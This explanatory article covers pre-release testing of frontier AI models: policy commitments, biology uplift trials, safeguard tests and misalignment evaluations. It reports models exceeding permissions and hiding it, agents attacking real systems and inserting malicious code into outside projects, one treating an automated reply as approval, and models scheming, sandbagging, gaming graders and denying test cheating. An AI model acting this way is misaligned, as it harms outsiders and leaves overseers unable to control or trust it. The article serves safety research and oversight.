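# Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour before release: proposed standards, company frameworks and the law

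## What is testing before release, and why are common rules wanted?

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Besides checking that these models work, developers try to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might deceive the people it works for or damage their systems. They mostly decide for themselves how to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into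 law.

### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good one to follow, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives dates and reasons. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.)

The model first learned from a very large body of text and other data, then received further training meant to make it an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Anthropic saved copies, or snapshots, at various points during training. Early signs suggested that the model was much stronger than its predecessors, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to review an early version's alignment, meaning whether it behaved as its makers intended, before employees could use it widely. The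 model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

Outsiders easily overlook internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before publishing the model's test results. Some problems in the company's safety processes came to light only after that use began.

Anthropic ran many tests of its own and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The deciding finding was that the model could, without human help, discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work.

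Anthropic made each of these decisions itself. Outside testers supplied findings, which the company weighed in its own risk assessment. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to hold the model back did not stem from the requirements of the company's written safety policy. The policy would therefore have allowed a general release on the same results.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had first run internal evaluations and had insiders and outsiders try to break the model. Anthropic continued to assess risks after the release. In the system card for the next version, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents disclosed in the meantime.

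Other developers' schedules differ in detail, but the outline is old for the field. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of good practice with no legal force, recommends testing earlier models before training a new one, then testing at checkpoints during training, extensively before deployment, and at regular intervals afterwards. It also distinguishes releases by their scale and whether they can be reversed. Internal use is small in scale. Public access through an API, which lets people use a model that stays on the company's computers, is much larger, but the company can still withdraw it. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can withdraw them. The UK government therefore advised companies to start with small or reversible releases.

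### What the tests look for

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting unknown software flaws is one, even if the model never uses it against anybody's wishes, because a criminal with access could ask the model to use it. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that goes against what the developer and the user intend. In an example from the same system card, the model got around a limit on its permissions and then covered up the workaround, though nobody had asked it to.

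A better-aligned model can still be riskier if it is more capable, because a single lapse can do more damage. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every available measure, and its lapses were rare. Anthropic still put the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models.

Testers use two broad methods. An evaluation is a structured test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. A typical example is Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview. It gives every model the same tasks, so others can reproduce and compare the scores. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its defences fail. A red-teamer might reword a request that the model refuses, or break it into harmless-looking steps, and keep trying until something gets through. Bengio and colleagues report that both tricks still sometimes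 work on models available to ordinary users. Red-teaming can find faults that no one thought to put in a benchmark, but a failed attack proves little, since a more patient attacker may succeed.

Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Developers add safeguards to a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and using separate filters to block them. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5, for example, as one of two configurations of a single new model. Axios reported that this configuration automatically sends certain questions about biology, chemistry or hacking to a weaker model. A tester needs a version without that protection to learn how much the underlying model could help a would-be poisoner, and Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of its models for such tests. To learn whether the protection works, the tester needs the finished product and tries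 to get a dangerous question past the filter. Good results on this second test don't show what would happen if a thief copied the weights and ran the model without the filter. For that reason, the UK government advised companies to give outside testers versions without safeguards, as well as access to the other components of the finished system.

### Why one company's caution may not be enough

Testing costs money and takes time, and the time is often the bigger problem. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that waited for the results before every release would always release models that were already out of date.

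Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and could each spend three more months testing it. If both do, neither gains on the other. If only one does, its rival can win customers during those three months, and the public is exposed to the rival's model anyway. Each company is better off commercially if it skips the extra tests, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both ran them. This is a collective-action problem. It is made worse because most of the people whom an engineered epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks would hurt have no say in the decision, and the harm to them does not appear in the company's accounts. A rule that binds both companies removes the commercial disadvantage of testing for longer.

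OpenAI's own Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), already raises this worry, warning of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Some experimental support comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants played a race game and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This suggests that a developer's position in the race can lead to recklessness even without a taste for risk, though a game cannot show how large the effect is in the industry.

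Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the 2026 version dropped this. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, the company reasoned that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers might take the lead. A company that only wanted to keep selling would give the same reason, but Williams and Freund think the problem is real. They add that a company which believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. They also report Anthropic's admission that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached high test results, because these would have triggered very costly measures.

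The argument for common rules has limits, because companies sometimes take precautions voluntarily. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version in 2023. Competition discourages precautions most when they are expensive. A common rule also helps only if all companies follow it. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's change to its policy, one participant quoted an older warning that voluntary commitments and even regulation "could be too hard to enforce across the board". Careful companies would then comply while careless ones carried on as before.

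Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to do the testing well, and a rule might lock in today's methods. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Tests can become outdated quickly. For example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe, and they were never enough to show that one is dangerous. If a legislature had required those tests in 2023, companies might still be spending money on them and learning almost nothing. Williams and Freund also hope that the industry will not settle on one approach too soon.

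This is a much stronger argument against rules that name particular tests than against rules that require a company to test by the best current methods and publish what it finds. But the looser rules have the drawback of letting the company judge which methods are best.

### From promises to laws, 2023 to 2026

The promises began in July 2023, when seven companies agreed at the White House to test their systems before release and to have independent experts do part of the work. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and the administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).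 The commitments were narrower than they sounded because, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, where they mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time.

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement in which governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models before and after deployment. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that the public should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States set up its own that month. The British institute became the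 AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

The Bletchley summit did not settle which models the new institutes would test, or when, as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted at the time. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to open their systems to testing before release had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

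The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more exact wording. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework describing how it tests for severe risks and what it does about the results. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, welcomed the promise in the UK government's *Historic first as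 companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a code of practice to help developers comply with it came out in 2025. By early 2026 California and New York had their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The code and both state laws call for frontier developers to have a safety framework and let others see it.

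### Proposed, voluntary or enforceable

News reports often don't distinguish between proposed, voluntary and enforceable rules. A rule is *proposed* if someone has drafted or recommended it but it does not yet bind or guide anyone. Examples include bills that have not passed and the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A rule is *voluntarily in place* if a company has promised to follow it, or already does, but remains free to change its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing. The White House, Bletchley and Seoul commitments are voluntary, even though governments announced them. A rule is *enforceable* if a public authority or court can compel a company to obey it or punish the company for breaking it.

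A single document can be partly enforceable and partly voluntary. If a law requires a company to publish a safety framework, publication is enforceable, but the tests the company promises in it are voluntary unless the law also requires the company to follow the framework.

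## How are dangerous capabilities tested?

It would be too dangerous to test whether a model could help start an epidemic by letting someone try, so testers use substitutes. They work out what an attacker would have to do, pick the steps where a model might make a difference, and measure the model on harmless tasks that resemble those steps. Much of the disagreement about the results is about how good the substitutes are.

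### From a feared harm to a test

Testing starts with threat modelling, which means describing who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would probably get stuck. Companies usually do this with specialists, using historical cases and forecasts of what models will be able to do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice.

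The choice of imagined attacker matters a great deal, because a model that can't teach a virologist anything may still greatly help an undergraduate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve developers and finds that several hardly describe the attacker at all. An exception is the policy of the AI company Magic, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Testers can design an experiment around that description, whereas a phrase like "well-resourced" gives them much less information.

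The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

The easiest way to check a model against a threshold is to compare it with an older model that the company has already judged acceptable. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the earlier judgment applies to it too. Anthropic used a similar comparison for alignment risk in July 2026, when its system card for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already public.

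Testers need a different argument for a stronger model. They may test whether it can supply a skill that specialists think holds attackers back, such as hands-on laboratory work. If it can't, attackers should still be unable to carry out the attack, provided the specialists chose the right bottleneck. Testers can avoid relying on that assumption by simulating the threat. People attempt a long part of the scenario in a harmless form, some with the model and some without. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that bottleneck tests and simulations are often hard to tell apart.

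### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. Attackers will presumably try hard, so testers have to as well. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. If a model knows the answers to 100 virology questions but refuses 40 of them, and refusals are marked wrong, it scores only 60. An attacker who gets past the refusals can get all 100 answers. Testers avoid this problem by using a "helpful only" version of the model, like Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum also advises them to check for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging is harder to spot than a refusal because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one.

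Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a hard task on 5% of tries will usually fail a test that allows only one. With five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success. Zhang asks whether five or 100 attempts better represents a real adversary, which can't be answered without knowing how much time and money the adversary has.

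Testers can also reword questions, show the model worked examples, give it software tools, or let it use more computing power. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats the model's safety results as valid for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model set to run more computation in parallel. But it tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could materially change the risk.

A high score shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it, so it is hard to know when to stop testing.

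### Three methods compared

Many tests run automatically. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research skills, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions written by virologists about practical laboratory problems. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker or work with the model on an open-ended problem and judge how helpful it is. An uplift trial compares the results of people who have the model with those of similar people who don't, and the difference is called the "uplift".

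| Method | Cost and speed | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | Cheap to repeat, relatively quick | What a model knows or can do alone, and how it compares with other models | Poor imitation of a person working with a model for weeks |
| Expert red-teaming | Slower, needs scarce specialists | Whether the model's help stands up to expert questioning | Results depend heavily on which experts take part |
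| Uplift trials | Slowest and most demanding, especially in a laboratory | Whether people achieve more with the model than without it | Often few participants, and newer models may appear before the results |

Pre-release schedules favour quicker methods. When METR (2026), an external research organisation that evaluates models, tested Claude Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research, it had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. A trial lasting months would not be possible in that time.

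Companies can run smaller trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

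But models seem to help much more with writing a plan than with making the experiment work. Zhang describes a study, published in March 2026, in which novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. The effect in a real laboratory was far smaller.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

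The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

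The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, which is not a meaningful difference.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the team pooled the data afterwards, it estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

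The range is wide because hardly anyone finished. The team had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant result even if AI truly doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

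The study's result is weaker evidence about later models. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3; GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials, which held participants back, but Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. The way participants used the models also held them back. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to look at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models could reduce the first problem, and practice or better software could reduce the second. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

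The trial was also easier than real life in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real beginner might do worse. Scientists could also misuse models, and a trial with novices cannot measure how much a model would help them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons.

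### Testing the safeguards

Once a company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, it has to test whether the safeguards work. Safeguards can fail by allowing a dangerous request or by blocking a harmless one, such as a student's homework question. A good test measures both failures, because a model that refused everything would block every dangerous request but be useless for legitimate ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts in three tiers: the few most dangerous topics, risky research that should be open to verified scientists, and ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

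Companies adjust this balance after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately strict filters that it expected to catch some harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A launch-day test of the biology filters would therefore have been out of date within two months. SecureBio now repeats its test regularly. Most models changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%.

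Test results also depend on which safeguards are covered. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on computer tasks without the extra protections it adds for customers. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the separate filters. For cyber requests, Anthropic temporarily gave these filters a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model or its filters to allow what they should block.

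### Anthropic's biology decisions in autumn 2026

After the tests, someone has to weigh different kinds of results and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the company can act as though the model has. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with biological weapons.

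In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether two models had reached CB-2, since it already treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1. On 1 September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later it came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, largely by comparing the two. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. These weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts. The company released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and 5.1. The reasoning is sensible, but it makes the judgment about Opus 5.5 depend on the uncertain one about Mythos 5.1.

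Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again as a less restricted version of a public Fable model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply to use it. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the biology results from the system card. Experts used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, with 16 people working on each. Thirteen people on one problem and 14 on the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days; the figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.

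That is a large increase in seven weeks, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. If the threshold is about whether a model can replace a rare expert, it is reasonable to give the model's poor judgment more weight than its fast literature review.

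Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but has doubts about the method. He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and thinks that such decisions come down to "vibes" once the data are in. Each model is a little better than the last, and each small step looks acceptable. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he is not convinced that these tests would reveal the resulting jump in capability in advance. One detail in the results supports him: the expert teams reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, which the model itself did not necessarily cause. Better tools might improve the results without a new model, and so without a new test before release.

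Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, which makes it harder to compare this autumn's judgments with those made before the change.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's filters after release, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and, with some further training, remove the model's tendency to refuse. Before an open-weight release, testers therefore have to try to make the model dangerous themselves and see what it can then do. They also have to allow for tools and training methods that do not exist yet, because people will still have the weights when those arrive.

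According to Zhang, OpenAI examined in August 2025 how well its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would resist tampering. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The leading models on that test were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risk, though open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already performed about as well.

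Such comparisons can justify a release, since a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. But every open release raises the baseline for the next comparison. A series of releases that each add only a little risk could together add a lot, and no company could take any of the models back.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have the most reason to decide in advance which attackers they are testing for. Zhang found that, as of April 2026, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little about this.

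## How is misaligned behaviour tested?

Tests for misaligned behaviour examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm and it could just as easily behave properly. Researchers call this tendency the model's propensity. Dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm.

A model's propensity to misbehave is harder to test than its capability. Testers can show that a model is able to break into a server with a single success, using any prompt they like. But if a tester tells a model to lie and it does, the tester has learned only that it follows instructions. A propensity test must give the model a choice, and its behaviour may then depend on how hard the task is or how clearly the rules are stated. Even a good result can be misleading, because a model trained to give whatever answer scores best will behave the same as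 a model trained to be honest, as long as honest answers score best.

Misaligned behaviour may also be rare, so a model can pass many tests and still cause problems once millions of people use it.

### How much is a clean result worth?

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time it does a certain kind of task. The chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can calculate how large *p* would have to be for that result to be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound.

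After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a model would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar uses. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, that the test tasks resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. These assumptions often don't hold. Suppose the 1,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated ten times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the scenario. The testers then have only 100 independent observations, and the bound rises to 3%. If they also catch only half of the failures, it doubles to 6%. If the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, the bound may not apply to real use at all.

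Rare failures would take too long to turn up in ordinary tasks, so testers set up situations that make them more likely.

### Staged scenarios

Testers stage scenarios in which the model gets a task, some tools and a reason to break a rule. In one, the model can get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, but the work would go much better if it broke the promise. In another, testers ask for software that is impossible to write, to see whether the model will claim to have written it. They check whether the model breaks the rule and whether it lies about this afterwards.

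Both examples come from a set of 13 scenarios that OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) ran the scenarios on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It repeated each scenario 100 times, counted how often the model schemed (for example, by lying or deliberately underperforming), and averaged the 13 rates.

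Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest averages. Reasoning in writing before acting did not reliably help. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini, which also reasons, did about as badly. Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's.

An average scheming rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many. A model that schemes in 65% of runs of one scenario and never in the other twelve has the same 5% average as a model that schemes in 5% of runs of every scenario. The first has one serious fault that its developer can study and perhaps fix, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed. That count is still limited evidence, because a model that doesn't scheme in 100 runs could have a true rate of about 3%.

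The numbers are less reliable for comparing companies than they appear. OpenAI developed almost all of the scenarios by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models failed. The scenarios could therefore make OpenAI's models look worse than a neutral set would, and could miss weaknesses that only Claude has. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic ran its tests on OpenAI's models and found some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in all of them except o3. It was also concerned that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could be misused. Some of its tests covered subjects, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI described as more specialised than its own research agenda. This is a good argument for companies testing each other's models, since a company is likely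 to test most thoroughly for the faults it already knows about.

When a model fails a staged scenario, testers know that it will misbehave in at least one situation where it has an alternative. They don't know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, because they chose the scenario for its difficulty.

Some behaviour may be too rare to appear even in staged scenarios. UK AISI tries to address this by starting some tests after the misbehaviour has begun. Working with Anthropic, it tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for sabotage of AI safety research. In one test, the model was only given research tasks. In the other, the record of its earlier reasoning and actions already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, and the testers observed whether it continued. If a model began sabotage once in 100,000 tasks, testers would probably never see it begin, but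 they could still measure how often it would continue. However, the overall risk depends on both rates, and the second test doesn't measure how often a model begins sabotage.

### Automated audits

People can write only so many scenarios and read only so many transcripts, so automated audits use AI models for both tasks. One model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions, such as the output of a computer command. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a widely used tool for these audits, as an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

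UK AISI had a particular reason to use simulated environments because, in July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute reported that this happened in 10 of the 122 runs of a single challenge. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its filters against cyber misuse, took two. The most serious was an attempt to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project.

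AISI then built a test for this behaviour in which the model could not reach any real systems, and used it on GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A supply-chain attack here means tampering with software that the target relies on but somebody else maintains. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, most of which placed the tested model partway through a difficult hacking exercise, with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. The instructions listed the systems it was allowed to attack. The internet seemed to be available but was not on the list.

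The auditor, usually Claude Opus 5, ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. The researchers switched off OpenAI's filters against such activity. They checked the AI judges against human reviewers and found no sign that the prompts had encouraged the attacks.

GPT-6 Astra tried to put malicious code into an outside project, the most serious stage, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in 0%, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

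The wording of the rules made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most unauthorised behaviour in early testing, Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to account for much of the behaviour, and a careful user could prevent most of it. However, Astra still reached the most serious stage in about 8% of runs where the instructions plainly ruled the attack out.

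Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs of these ten scenarios. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person might have read the reply the same way, but Astra sometimes went ahead after stating in its reasoning that the message was automated. The two older models never asked for permission. The test can't show how often Astra would have stopped if a human supervisor had said no, which matters when deciding how closely to supervise it.

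The 29% does not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in normal use, because the instructions for writing the scenarios included guidance on what tends to produce the behaviour, and customers normally use the model with its filters on. The difference between Astra and Sol is more informative, since both faced the same kind of situation. However, Astra reasoned more often than the older models about whether its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase.

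Automated audits let testers try many more situations than they could write by hand, but the auditor can make a mistake in the simulation, such as giving the wrong output for a command, and the judge can misread what happened. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed relevant statements in Astra's reasoning when analysing a whole transcript at once, so the researchers also assessed each message separately. Testers cannot rely on asking the model what it did instead. UK AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating on tests attempted to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked. Audits also find only the kinds of behaviour their designers look for. The Astra simulations covered one kind of attack during one kind of work, and the researchers thought it very unlikely that they had found every form of undesirable behaviour.

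### Comparing versions from the same training run

Tests of a finished model reveal little about how it came to behave as it does. To investigate this, developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a bad tendency grows from one checkpoint to the next, something in the training is probably encouraging it.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of misaligned behaviour. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model could learn from this to aim for high scores instead of what its developers intended, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers intend, so a reward-seeking model usually behaves the same way as one that aims for what its developers intended.

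*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the two copies then behaved differently, each in line with its own grader, the model was probably acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

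The team tested the copies on a version of the scenario in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool. Each result is based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

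The late checkpoint broke the promise in close to 87% of runs before it was trained on any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it keep the promise nine times out of ten. A model like this could do very well on an honesty test because the test appears to reward honesty. The results were similar in a second scenario, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

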